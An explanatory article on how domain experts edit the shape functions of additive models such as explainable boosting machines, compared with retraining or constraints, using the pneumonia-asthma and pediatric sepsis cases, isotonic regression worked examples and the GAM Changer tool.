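# Expert Correction of Learned Model Components Compared with Retraining

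## What is corrected: additive models, neural networks and the pneumonia example

A machine-learning model is a formula whose numbers a computer has fitted to past examples. The fitting can go wrong, and even a model that matches the examples well can contain something that does harm once people act on its output. Whoever finds such a fault can retrain the model on other data or under other constraints, or change the faulty part of the trained model directly. The person best placed to recognise the fault is often a domain expert, such as a physician, who knows the subject the model predicts but may know little about machine learning.

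The standard example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), in which Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained a model on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia, 10.86% of whom died. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. The model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

Researchers had found this pattern twenty years earlier, in a large mid-1990s project that tried several methods on pneumonia records. A rule-learning program produced the rule that asthma means lower risk. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5. The researchers still set the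 networks aside, reasoning that they had surely learned the asthma pattern too and that nobody could inspect them for similar patterns. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnant women may also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned to send them home.

### Accurate in the records, dangerous at the door

In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues say this is because hospitals usually sent the asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the care was effective enough to produce the difference. They state this as fact but give no admission counts. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) write only that researchers suspect earlier care was the cause, which seems the safer wording.

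A model fitted to such records estimates how likely a patient is to die given the care that similar patients received in the past. van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care" and use the asthma case as one of their examples. The admission decision depends instead on how likely the patient is to die if treated at home. The two risks may be close for many patients, but not for asthmatics, whose estimated risk is low only because similar patients received intensive care. If doctors used that low estimate to decide admission, asthmatics would lose that care.

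*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the same 14,199 inpatients. The researchers acknowledged they were assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would test this, but they ruled it out as unethical. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) did include outpatients, but it still could not show how some of the patients its best model would have sent home would have fared there. The model recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients, and 132 of those 394 had been treated in hospital.

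Ordinary testing cannot expose a fault like this. The asthmatics in the test set got the same care as those in the training set, so a model that rates them as low-risk does well on them. Someone who knows medicine has to inspect the model itself to find the fault.

### The additive model

Looking is possible because the 2015 model is an additive model: its output is a sum of separate terms, each depending on one input or on a pair of inputs. In symbols:

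g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so its expected value E[y] is the probability of death. The value of input j, such as age, is xⱼ, and its shape function fⱼ is a curve or set of bars showing what the input adds at each value. Each interaction term fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for two inputs together, and β₀ is a constant baseline. The pneumonia model has 46 shape functions, one per input, and interaction terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Keeping the terms this simple did not reduce accuracy on these data. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is much harder to read.

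The function g converts the probability p to the scale on which the terms add up. For yes/no prediction, that scale is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The sum of all the terms is the score s, and p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score back to a probability. A score of 0 means 50%, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Caruana and colleagues give a baseline of −2.197 (about 10%), a score of +0.35 for age 86, and "a full point or more" for a fever above 41.5°C. The example here is an 86-year-old patient with such a fever, assuming that the fever adds exactly 1 and every other term adds zero.

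| Term | Adds | Score so far | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.197 | 10.0% |
| Age 86 | +0.35 | −1.847 | 13.6% |
| Fever above 41.5°C | +1.00 | −0.847 | 30.0% |

The same 0.35 for age adds 3.6 percentage points to the predicted probability for a patient without the fever and 6.8 points for a patient with it, so editors work on the score and then check the probabilities.

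If the patient also has asthma, the model adds an asthma score to the sum. Caruana and colleagues plot this score without giving its value, so this example assumes −0.3. The patient's total score then falls to −1.147 and the probability to 24.1%. Setting the asthma score to zero returns the probability to 30.0% and leaves the other terms in the sum unchanged.

### How the curves come about

A shape function of this kind is a step function. The software divides an input's range into bins and stores one score per bin in a table. To make a prediction, it looks up one score for each term and adds them. According to *EBM Internals*, in the documentation for the widely used package InterpretML, the tables also have a slot for missing values and, for categorical inputs, one for categories absent from the training data. An edit to an additive model overwrites scores in these tables.

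Some bins contain no patients. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on the pneumonia records added 0.22 to the risk score for heart rates between 38 and 125, roughly the normal range, although the records contain no patient in that range. The model had interpolated between the scores for dangerously slow and dangerously fast pulses. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients and entered in the database as zero, and the model gave those patients −0.04. The problem with the asthma bar is different, because it is based on plenty of data that measure the wrong thing.

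The usual program for building such tables is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, released as a faster implementation of the algorithm behind the 2015 model. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, describe the training for a model of earthquake damage. Training starts from a constant, the log-odds of the share of positive cases, so every case initially gets the same prediction. The program calculates the errors and fits a decision tree to them, using only one input. The tree has at most three leaves, so its output takes at most three values. The program multiplies this output by a learning rate of 0.01, adds it to the model, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. After the last input it begins again, for up to 5,000 rounds,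 and stops early if accuracy on separate validation data has not improved for 50 rounds.

Since each tree uses a single input, all the trees for age add up to one step function, the shape function for age. The program then adds interaction terms by trying a small tree on every pair of inputs, keeping the pairs that most reduce the remaining error, and training those in the same rotation. Finally, it subtracts each term's average over the training data from that term and adds it to the constant. This leaves the predictions unchanged, but zero on every graph now marks that term's average contribution.

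The slow rotation among inputs matters to anyone who plans to edit the model. If the program fitted the age curve as fully as it could before turning to the number of other diseases, the age curve would absorb effects that belong to both. Taking tiny steps on each input in turn splits these effects between the related curves, and the order of the inputs hardly matters. Because the effects are split, Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining would change the curves of the remaining inputs. Wang and colleagues are right that an editor can change one shape function without changing the others, because the model only adds them up, but training shaped each curve alongside all the others, including the faulty one.

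### Neural networks

A neural network has no such tables. The one that Cooper and colleagues trained in 1997 had 63 inputs (the 46 variables plus a second, categorised copy of 17 of them), eight hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a number, called a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a smooth nonlinear function. The network had about 600 weights in all. Training adjusts them together in small steps to bring the output closer to the recorded outcomes.

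Eight weights connect the asthma input to the eight hidden units, and none of them gives the effect of asthma on risk. Each weight raises or lowers a hidden unit's sum. Because the unit's function is nonlinear, the result of that change depends on what the other 62 inputs contribute to the sum. The effect on risk also depends on the weight from the hidden unit to the output, and some units may raise the risk while others lower it. Someone could set all eight asthma weights to zero so that the network treats asthmatics as if their records did not mention asthma, but this is possible only because asthma is an input.

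A language model has no input for the fact that someone wants to correct. Most language models are transformers, networks that split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. A typical layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token's vector h separately, and it resembles the pneumonia network:

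new h = h + W_out · σ(W_in · h)

The matrix W_in turns the vector into the values of a larger set of hidden units, the nonlinear function σ transforms those values, and W_out turns the result back into a vector of the original length, which the layer adds to h. Each hidden unit's row in W_in determines which vectors switch it on, and its column in W_out determines what it adds when it is on. Many methods for correcting single facts use weight editing, which changes chosen weights in these matrices by a calculated amount.

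A model with a few billion weights might use vectors of 4,096 numbers and 16,384 hidden units per layer. The two matrices then contain about 134 million weights, and the model has about thirty such layers. Even when a hidden unit has one recognisable function, a fact can depend on many units across several layers, and those units are also used for unrelated sentences. A single weight therefore has no graph that an expert could inspect and redraw. Wang and colleagues judged in 2022 that changes to a network's neurons were likely to have unknown effects, though they did not measure this.

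### Edit, fine-tuning, retraining

The logistic regression model of the 1990s had also learned that asthma lowers risk. A person could change its asthma weight from negative to zero or to a positive number. An edit is a direct change of this kind to a learned part of a trained model, made without refitting the whole model.

Caruana and colleagues list other repairs for the same project's neural networks. The researchers could have left asthmatics out of the data, dropped the asthma input, or relabelled every asthmatic as a death, which would have conflated intensive care with dying. All of these require retraining, which means fitting a model again from the start on the same or changed data, inputs or constraints. Any of them might have fixed the asthma problem, but the researchers still rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing.

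Fine-tuning continues training an existing neural network on new examples, often a small number. The person doing the fine-tuning chooses the examples, and the training procedure determines which weights change and by how much.

### Four tests, and one question they leave open

*Reach* is the extent to which an edit takes effect in the cases it should cover. If someone corrects the name of a company's chief executive in a language model, the model should also give the new name when a user rephrases the question. In the pneumonia model, raising the asthma bar changes the prediction for every patient whose record lists asthma, and only for those patients. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and suspected the same cause, but the asthma edit doesn't correct either of those effects.

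*Locality* is how well an edit avoids changing cases it was not meant to change, such as the chief executives of other companies. An edit to an additive model can be perfectly local. If the editor changes only the bar for patients with asthma, all other patients keep exactly the same score. Deleting the whole asthma term, however, also affects patients without asthma. Because each term averages to zero, their bar sits slightly above zero, so deleting the term slightly lowers their scores.

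A *side effect* is any unintended change, including lost accuracy or general ability. For example, an edited language model might name the right executive but get worse at arithmetic. Lower accuracy isn't always a side effect, though. In the pneumonia model, the editor knowingly accepts a slight loss of accuracy on test patients from the old records, which should occur because the asthma pattern being removed holds in those records.

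*Durability* is how well an edit survives later edits, fine-tuning, retraining and changes in the data. If a hospital retrains the pneumonia model on new records while asthmatics still go straight to intensive care, the asthma bar will most likely drop below zero again.

An edit can pass all four tests and still be a mistake, because the tests don't check whether the intended change was right. Caruana and colleagues allow for either removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Wang and colleagues, working with a physician, later removed the effect of asthma and called that conservative, since asthmatics may well be at higher risk than average. How much higher can't be estimated from the 14,199 records, because they include no patients treated at home, with or without asthma. The estimate has to come from the expert's judgement, which can be wrong.

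## Deciding whether to edit an additive model or retrain it

Physicians could guess why the asthma bar in the pneumonia model was wrong, but many odd-looking curves have no known explanation, and the right repair depends on the cause. Retraining on the same data rarely helps, because training keeps any pattern that reduces the error on the records. The asthma pattern does reduce it, so a second model will learn it too.

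### Where odd curves come from

The table lists the common causes and the remedies that can fix each one. A constraint here is a rule the developer sets that a curve may only rise or only fall.

| Cause | New data | Constraint | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | Only if care differed or the records include it | Corrects the direction, not the size | Yes, with a value from the expert |
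| Too few cases | Yes | Often | Yes, as a stopgap |
| Wrong or missing values in a bin of their own | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Imputed values mixed with real ones | Yes, or recode and retrain | No | No |
| Missing input or interaction term | Yes, if they supply the input | No | Only roughly |
| Overfitting | Yes | Yes, if the true curve only rises or only falls | Yes |
| True but surprising pattern | Would confirm it | Would add an error | Would add an error |

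Wang and colleagues found a likely treatment effect, like the one behind the asthma bar, in a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The risk score dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The team's physician suspected that doctors had given these children fever medicine and waited to see how they responded, so that any sepsis treatment fell outside the period the model covers. The physician flattened the dip. More records from the same hospital would only have made it look more certain.

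The same model gave children with very low blood pressure a lower risk than children with moderately low blood pressure. Only 19 of 5,000 sampled patients had readings more than 20 points below normal for their age, so a few cases could have distorted the curve, and the team thought those readings were most likely errors. If the problem is simply too few cases, more data would fix it. Until then, an editor can set the score to match the neighbouring bins, as the physician did.

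Whether an edit can correct for bad or missing values depends on whether they share a bin with good ones. In the pneumonia records, missing heart rates were coded as zero, away from every real pulse, so Chen and colleagues could repair the empty normal range by giving it roughly the score of the patients coded as zero. No such edit was possible for the P/F ratio in a model of deaths in intensive care. This ratio measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, and a value near 1000 is healthy. It was missing for 60% of patients, typically because doctors could see that the patient's oxygen was fine and skipped the test. The gaps had been filled with the average of the measured values, 323.6, which put a large group of healthy patients in the same bin as a few sick ones. The curve therefore plunges at 323, and any single score for that bin is wrong for one group or the other. The repair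 is to give missing values their own code and retrain. Two more advanced imputation methods, which estimate each missing value from the patient's other data, did not help. They also filled in ratios well below 1000, and they spread the distortion over the whole range from 0 to 800.

A treatment effect is one kind of missing input, since the records don't include the care that explains the outcome. In other cases the model has the inputs but doesn't combine them in the right way. Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, trained an EBM to set the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm. One of its curves raised output when the farm had so far delivered more than it had sold, and lowered it when the farm had delivered less. That makes sense while the operator is deliberately holding output down. But a surplus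 or shortfall can also come from a bad wind forecast, and redrawing a single curve cannot separate the two cases. The researchers replaced the curve with an interaction term that also depends on the forecast error.

Overfitting means that a model has learned accidents of its training data, and small bumps in a curve are a typical sign. These bumps can persist even with a lot of data. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 68,345 men treated for prostate cancer and still found bumps where it predicted better survival for more advanced tumours, some of them in ranges with plenty of patients. The model was built with XGBoost, which combines larger decision trees, so its curves were averages over its predictions and not terms of a sum. The researchers point out that training can produce many equally accurate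 models with different curves. Overfitting is the one cause for which retraining on the same data may help, although a second fit can also replace one bump with another.

Sometimes a curve that looks wrong is right. The sepsis model put the lowest risk at about five breaths a minute below the official norm for the child's age. The team did not edit it, because healthy adults also breathe more slowly than the middle of their official range.

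Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to edit a loan model. Applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than applicants with a little. Five of the seven found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of those five raised these applicants' scores anyway, one of them because they thought a model should not lower people's scores for having no debt. That person's edit was a decision about fairness, which data cannot show to be right or wrong.

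### Better records and different weights

Getting better records is the best solution when possible. Chen and colleagues would have preferred the true heart rates to an edit, but it is often impossible to recover such data.

A developer can also keep the records and change how much each one counts, since InterpretML's training function accepts a weight for each record. Reweighting can help if the sample contains too few old people, for example, but it can't make up for patients who are missing from the data entirely, such as asthmatics treated at home.

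Bruninx and colleagues partly offset the cost of removing terms from their EBM by giving more weight to the most profitable decisions. The EBM imitated a neural network that controlled the wind farm well but that nobody could inspect. With all its terms, the EBM left the farm paying an average of €0.36 per megawatt of capacity in each 15-minute trading period, compared with €3.22 without any control. Keeping only the terms that a market expert could justify raised the cost to €0.63 and lowered R², the share of the variation in the network's decisions that the EBM reproduced, from 0.61 to 0.57. The weighting then reduced the cost to €0.58.

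### Dropping an input and refitting

Removing a suspicious input is less safe than it looks, because its effect comes back if the input is correlated with one that stays in the model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one data scientist removed an input whenever domain experts thought its curve was wrong, and another worked at a company where a legal compliance team decided which inputs to exclude.

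In an invented example, a linear regression predicts how ill a pneumonia patient becomes, on a numeric scale, from two yes/no inputs, x₁ for an inhaler prescription and x₂ for asthma.

y = c + b·x₁ + a·x₂, with b = 0.5 and a = −1

Of the patients with an inhaler, 70% have asthma; of those without one, 10% do. The slope of asthma on inhalers, d, is therefore 0.6, and x₂ = k + d·x₁ + u, where k is 0.1 and u is the part of asthma that inhalers do not predict. Putting this into the first equation gives

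y = (c + a·k) + (b + a·d)·x₁ + a·u

Without asthma among the inputs, a·u is noise, and the inhaler coefficient becomes b + a·d = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. The group averages give the same result: relative to c, patients with an inhaler average 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2 and patients without one average −0.1, a difference of −0.1. Having an inhaler now lowers the predicted severity instead of raising it, because it partly stands in for asthma. If the developer instead deletes the asthma term after training, b stays at 0.5.

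The refitted coefficient is sometimes the right one. If the hospital stops recording asthma, treats everyone as before and only wants to forecast how ill its patients will become, −0.1 is the best coefficient available. But it is wrong for a developer who dropped asthma in order to remove its effect.

The formula is exact only for linear regression, but the same thing happens in an EBM, whose curves also split the effects of correlated inputs. Garve demonstrated this in *Monotone models*, a discussion on InterpretML's GitHub page, using an outcome that was the sum of two random inputs and a third column that copied the first. The trained EBM rated each copy half as important as the second input. Deleting one copy after training therefore removes only half the effect, so anyone who deletes a term should also look at the curves of related inputs.

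### Constraints during and after fitting

A developer can force a curve to be monotone, so that it only rises or only falls, instead of removing it. Many programs can do this during fitting by skipping any tree split that would move the score in the forbidden direction.

The other way is to train freely and correct the curve afterwards with isotonic regression, which finds the rising (or falling) curve closest to the original. If fₖ is the learned score in bin k and nₖ the number of cases there, the new scores zₖ minimise

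Σ nₖ(fₖ − zₖ)², subject to z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_K

Suppose a bin of 100 patients has a score of 0.4 and the next bin, with 300 patients, has 0.2. Isotonic regression gives both bins the weighted average, 0.25. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes another advantage of this method for models with a formal privacy guarantee, which limits how much they reveal about any one person. Isotonic regression needs only the finished curves and bin counts, so it uses no more of the permitted disclosure, while a constraint during training may use more.

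The two methods can produce quite different models. The table below continues the inhaler example and assumes that half the patients have an inhaler. The last column gives the increase in mean squared error on the old records. The average prediction remains correct in every version.

| Model | Inhaler coefficient | Asthma coefficient | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Asthma dropped, then refitted | −0.1 | none | 0.15 |
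| Refitted; asthma may not lower the prediction | −0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Refitted; neither input may lower the prediction | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Asthma term deleted, or made monotone, after training | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

Constraining the asthma coefficient during fitting has the same result as dropping asthma. The coefficient satisfies the constraint, but the inhaler coefficient picks up the effect. This model would even score higher on an ordinary accuracy test than the one with the deleted term, because recovering the asthma effect through the inhaler coefficient makes it more accurate on the old records.

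This is why InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation recommends making curves monotone after fitting. Rich Caruana, who led the 2015 pneumonia work, argued in the GitHub discussion that almost every complex dataset has correlated inputs and that the problem affects every learning method, not just EBMs.

Several users disagreed. Garve thought that a correction afterwards merely overrides what the model has learned, and that users have to deal with correlated inputs either way. Another user, who modelled gas consumption from the weather, found that when a curve that should rise suddenly steps down, smoothing it afterwards cannot reveal which side of the step is wrong. A third needed every input to be monotone because lenders must give rejected applicants a sensible reason, and cannot tell them that their debt is both too high and too low. Caruana agreed that constraints during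 fitting are best in that situation. When every input is constrained, much less of the effect can shift to other inputs, but the fourth row of the table shows a possible drawback, which is that the inhaler's own effect of 0.5 is also lost.

InterpretML's developers have since added support for constraints during fitting, but they still almost always recommend correcting the model after fitting. They make exceptions for exploratory work and for cases where the model's developer is certain of an effect's direction, as with a physical law. One practical advantage of a constraint during fitting is that the program can reapply it at every retraining, whereas retraining erases an edit.

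Making a curve monotone after training also does not guarantee that the feature's total effect is monotone. InterpretML's function changes one term and leaves the interaction terms alone, so the total effect of age can still fall somewhere even if the age curve only rises. According to the documentation, users who need the whole effect to be monotone should exclude those interaction terms. The function is also easy to misuse. InterpretML's tutorial *Interpretable Classification* applies it in one line to force the predicted chance of a high income to rise with age, although many people earn less once they retire.

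Two studies from September 2026 tested constraints applied both during and after fitting, though neither used EBMs. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (Lee, 2026) simulated cancer trials in which toxicity could only rise with the dose. It compared two tree-based methods, one constrained during fitting and one corrected afterwards, with three simpler formulas. Tree-based methods had the lowest average error on four of seven dose curves. Dose was the only input, so no correlated input could absorb its effect.

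Kim and Mak (2026), in *Isotonic surrogate modeling for computer experiments with many input variables*, predicted how far an aircraft wing bends from 11 inputs, each of which can only increase the bending. An existing method of each kind did worse than a model with no constraints, probably because both had to use a coarse grid to finish within 30 minutes. Kim and Mak's new model, which adds up one curve per input, transforms the sum and imposes the constraints during fitting, did better than the unconstrained model. This result supports imposing constraints during fitting when all inputs are monotone, a practice InterpretML's developers accept in that case. Neither study tests the case that worries them, in which a developer constrains some inputs but leaves correlated inputs unconstrained.

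More is known about how much constraints imposed during fitting reduce accuracy. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) compared constrained and unconstrained models on five credit datasets using three programs. The relative loss in AUC ranged from about zero to 2.9%. It was smallest for a dataset with more than 800,000 training loans and three constrained inputs, and largest for one with 7,352 Polish companies and constraints on 41 of 64 inputs. For the Polish companies, the Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities, was also about 13% worse.

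Vallon and colleagues imposed nine constraints on their prostate cancer model, for example that survival may only fall with age, and the AUC was 0.77 with and without them. The constraints improved accuracy when the training set had only 100 or 200 patients. *ParamBoost* (2026), which presents an additive model made of smooth cubic pieces, reports only a modest loss of accuracy from constraints.

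However, a small loss of accuracy does not prove that a constraint has worked. In the inhaler example, the constrained refit also lost less accuracy than the deletion, because it moved the effect to another input.

Koklev also reversed the constraints so that, for instance, a higher income had to raise the risk of default. With XGBoost, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. Koklev takes this as evidence that the original directions were right, which is reasonable for loans. On the pneumonia records, the same test would probably support the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

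Edits can reduce accuracy very little by comparison. When Wang and colleagues raised the pneumonia risk of the oldest patients to that of slightly younger ones, accuracy fell by 0.0004, or two more wrong classifications among 5,000 patients. But the edit affected only 28 of those patients, so overall accuracy could hardly have changed. Among those 28, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points.

### Whether retraining is more objective

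Some developers retrain with different settings until the curve looks right. One data scientist in the study by Wang and colleagues trained several models this way and kept the accurate ones that had the expected trends. Retraining felt more "objective" to this person than changing a curve by hand. Another participant worried that an editing tool would let anyone add whatever relationship they wanted.

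An advantage of retraining is that it restricts people to curves that some fit to the data can produce. If a bump in the age curve disappears under slightly different settings and accuracy stays the same, the data gave little support for the bump. An expert who wrongly expects a curve to fall where the data clearly rise will have trouble finding settings that produce it, but can still make that change by editing the curve directly.

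But this restriction helps only when the data are enough to settle the question. In the pneumonia records they aren't, so the restriction keeps the fault in the model. Retraining also still leaves the decision to people. The data scientist who kept the models with the expected trends relied on expectations, as an editor does, and so did the compliance team that picked the inputs. Since equally accurate models can have different curves, someone who tries enough settings may well find a model that matches a mistaken belief.

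The search can also be harder to review than an edit. A reviewer can compare an edited curve with the original, but developers may not keep a record of the models they rejected. New settings can change every curve in the model, so a developer watching the age curve may miss a change in the blood pressure curve.

Vallon and colleagues recorded clinicians' judgements before they retrained. They asked five clinicians how each input should affect survival, identified the inputs on which a majority agreed on a direction, and discussed those with their main clinical collaborator before imposing any constraint. A developer who prefers to search through settings could do something similar by writing down the expected curve first and logging the rejected models.

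## Editing a shape function in an additive model

Overwriting a curve's table of scores by hand takes some programming, which many physicians have never learned. Wang and colleagues therefore built GAM Changer, a free tool for editing the curves on screen. (GAM stands for generalized additive model, the usual technical name for an additive model.) They described a prototype in *GAM Changer* (2021) and the finished tool in 2022. The tool runs on the user's computer, in a web browser or a programming notebook.

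### From selecting bins to saving the model

The user loads a trained model and a sample of records. With up to about 5,000 records, the tool can update its figures instantly. It opens on the curve for the input with the largest average effect on the score, in either direction. The user draws a box around the bins to change and picks an operation from a toolbar. The curve changes at once, and the user can accept or discard the result.

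Two panels help with that decision. One shows accuracy, AUC and a table of right and wrong predictions for the original model, the model after the last edit and the current one. The user can calculate these figures for all records, for the selected bins only, or for one group, such as women. The narrower views are more informative when an edit changes only a few bins.

The other panel shows who the edit affects. For every input, the tool compares the selected patients with all patients in the training data. If pₖ is the share of all patients in bin k and qₖ the share of the selected patients, the difference is

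d = √Σ(pₖ − qₖ)²

and the panel lists the inputs with the largest d first. If half of all patients are women but 70% of the selected ones are, d is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. The formula favours inputs with few bins. Suppose an input has 100 equally full bins and the selected patients are spread evenly over only 50 of them. That is a much stronger link than the one with sex, yet d is only 0.1, so it is worth reading past the top of the list.

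When the user accepts an edit, the tool saves a snapshot of the model with the time and an automatic description, and the user can add the reason for the edit. The user can go back to any snapshot, and must review and confirm every edit before saving the model. The saved file includes the full history, so a reviewer can follow every change.

### The operations

*Move* lets the user drag the selected bins up or down. It suits an expert who has a particular value in mind, such as a positive score for asthma. *Align* gives all the selected bins the same score, which can be the leftmost bin's, the rightmost bin's, or the average weighted by the number of training cases. *Interpolate* draws a straight line from the first selected bin to the last, and a variant fits a regression line instead. *Delete* sets the selected scores to zero, the term's average contribution.

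*Make monotone* applies isotonic regression, the method described earlier for finding the closest curve that only rises or only falls, to the selected bins. The calculation is short enough to do by hand. Take four bins with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, holding 100, 50, 150 and 80 patients, and suppose the curve should rise. The only fall is from the second bin to the third, so the two bins are pooled at their weighted average:

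(50 × 0.5 + 150 × 0.3) / (50 + 150) = 70 / 200 = 0.35

The scores are now 0.2, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6, which never decrease from one bin to the next, so the calculation stops. If the first bin had started at 0.4, its score would be higher than the pooled pair's, and all three bins would merge at (100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.35) / 300, or about 0.37.

A straight line through the same bins gives a different result:

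| Bin | Patients | Learned score | Made monotone | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The line does not account for how many patients each bin holds. It raises the scores of the 150 patients in the third bin by 0.17, while isotonic regression raises them by 0.05. A patient in that bin with a total score of −2 has a predicted risk of 11.9%, which the line raises to 13.8% and isotonic regression to 12.5%. The line also raises the average score of all 380 patients by 0.04, whereas isotonic regression leaves it unchanged. The sum of squared changes, weighted by the number of patients in each bin, is almost four times as large for the line (5.6 against 1.5).

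A straight line is still the better choice for removing a sudden upward jump, because isotonic regression does not change a curve that is already rising.

Making a curve monotone is also less cautious than it may seem, because it removes dips partly by lowering bumps. In the example, it lowers the curve by 0.15 for 50 patients. An editor who doesn't want to lower anyone's predicted risk can instead raise the third bin to match the second, which gives 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

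### What a deletion does to the risk

Suppose a model adds −0.4 to a patient's score for having asthma, and an editor changes that value to zero. The score of every patient with asthma rises by 0.4, which changes the predicted risk of three such patients as follows.

| Score before | Risk before | Score after | Risk after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 11.9% | −1.6 | 16.8% | 4.9 |
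| 0 | 50.0% | 0.4 | 59.9% | 9.9 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 3.4 | 96.8% | 1.5 |

The edit multiplies the odds of death by about 1.5 in each row. The risk rises most for the middle patient, but the edit may matter more for another patient. If a hospital admitted everyone with a risk above 15%, for example, only the first patient's treatment would change.

### The sepsis model

The sepsis model was the more heavily edited of Wang and colleagues' two medical models. It used the records of 26,564 children from a large hospital and had an AUC of 0.865 on the 20% held out for testing. Seven of its inputs are measurements such as temperature and heart rate. The other 83 record whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appears in the stated reason for the visit. The model predicts whether a child was treated for sepsis, so the AUC measures how well it predicts doctors' decisions, some of which may have been wrong.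 A physician on the team trained the model and later edited it during a video call with three other researchers.

The temperature curve had the expected U shape, with higher risk for children who were very hot or very cold, but it also had a peak at about 96°F. The physician saw no reason why a child at 96°F should be at higher risk than a colder child at 95°F, and drew a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F. At the other end, the curve had several small dips between 104 and 105.5°F, beyond the dip that the physician attributed to fever medicine. The physician made this stretch monotone, worried that a child might die because their temperature fell in a dip and the model did not flag the risk. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the physician said. Making the stretch monotone probably also lowered the scores of some children between the dips, for the reason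 given above.

Breathing rate is measured relative to the norm for the child's age. The predicted risk fell for children more than 21 breaths a minute below the norm, which has no physiological explanation, so the team levelled the curve there. They also made it monotone from 7 to 40 breaths above the norm, because faster breathing in that range should only raise the risk. They considered a straight line but rejected it because it would have erased a rough plateau from 8 to 28 breaths above the norm. Rates in that range are common in children with bronchiolitis or asthma, who are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis.

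The physician levelled the curve for very low blood pressure, giving every reading more than 15 points below the norm a score of 0.38. Some of these readings were probably errors, but the physician preferred a false alarm to a missed case of sepsis. For the same reason, the team kept a sudden rise in risk for readings more than 95 points above the norm, which were also probably errors. They drew a straight line through unexplained fluctuations between 60 and 80 points above the norm.

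The preference for false alarms doesn't explain every edit. Removing the peak at 96°F lowered the predicted risk for some children with low body temperatures, and the physician based that edit on physiology alone. Wang and colleagues don't quantify how the sepsis edits affected the model's predictions. They planned to adapt the edited model for a large hospital and monitor it there, which would be a better test than accuracy on the old records.

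### The pneumonia model

For the pneumonia model, a machine-learning researcher operated the tool and discussed each edit with a physician and two other colleagues. The model had an AUC of 0.853 on the 30% of records kept for testing.

The predicted probability of death jumped between the ages of 86 and 87. Wang and colleagues reported an increase of 4.89%, but the size of the increase depends on the rest of the patient's record, which they did not describe. They were concerned that patients just below the jump would look safer than they were and miss out on care, so they drew a straight line from 81 to 87 to make the risk rise gradually.

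Past age 100, the risk dropped to about the level of patients 30 years younger. This could be chance, since there were few such patients, or people who live that long may really be more likely to survive pneumonia. The physicians were unwilling to deny care to very old people without strong evidence, so the team gave these patients the same score as slightly younger ones.

The edit affected 28 patients and added two errors, both false positives, in which the edited model classifies patients who survived as deaths. Their survival in hospital does not show that they would have been safe at home. The other 26 patients' scores also changed, but accuracy changes only when a patient's predicted class changes. The panel of related inputs showed that women were overrepresented among the 28, as expected at that age.

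The team used the delete operation to remove the effect of asthma. They report no measured effect for this edit or the one between 81 and 87.

### The same edits in code

People corrected curves with their own code before GAM Changer existed. One data scientist in finance told Wang and colleagues about a program that automatically smoothed curves, made them monotone and removed the effects of missing values. InterpretML now has functions for some of these tasks. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of interpret*, its developers added `monotonize` in May 2023 and most of the other editing functions that August.

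| Edit | In InterpretML |
|---|---|
| Move, align or interpolate | Overwrite the bins' entries in `term_scores_` |
| Delete the effect of some bins | Set their entries in `term_scores_` to zero |
| Delete a whole term | `scale` with a factor of 0, or `remove_terms` |
| Delete an input and every term that uses it | `remove_features` |
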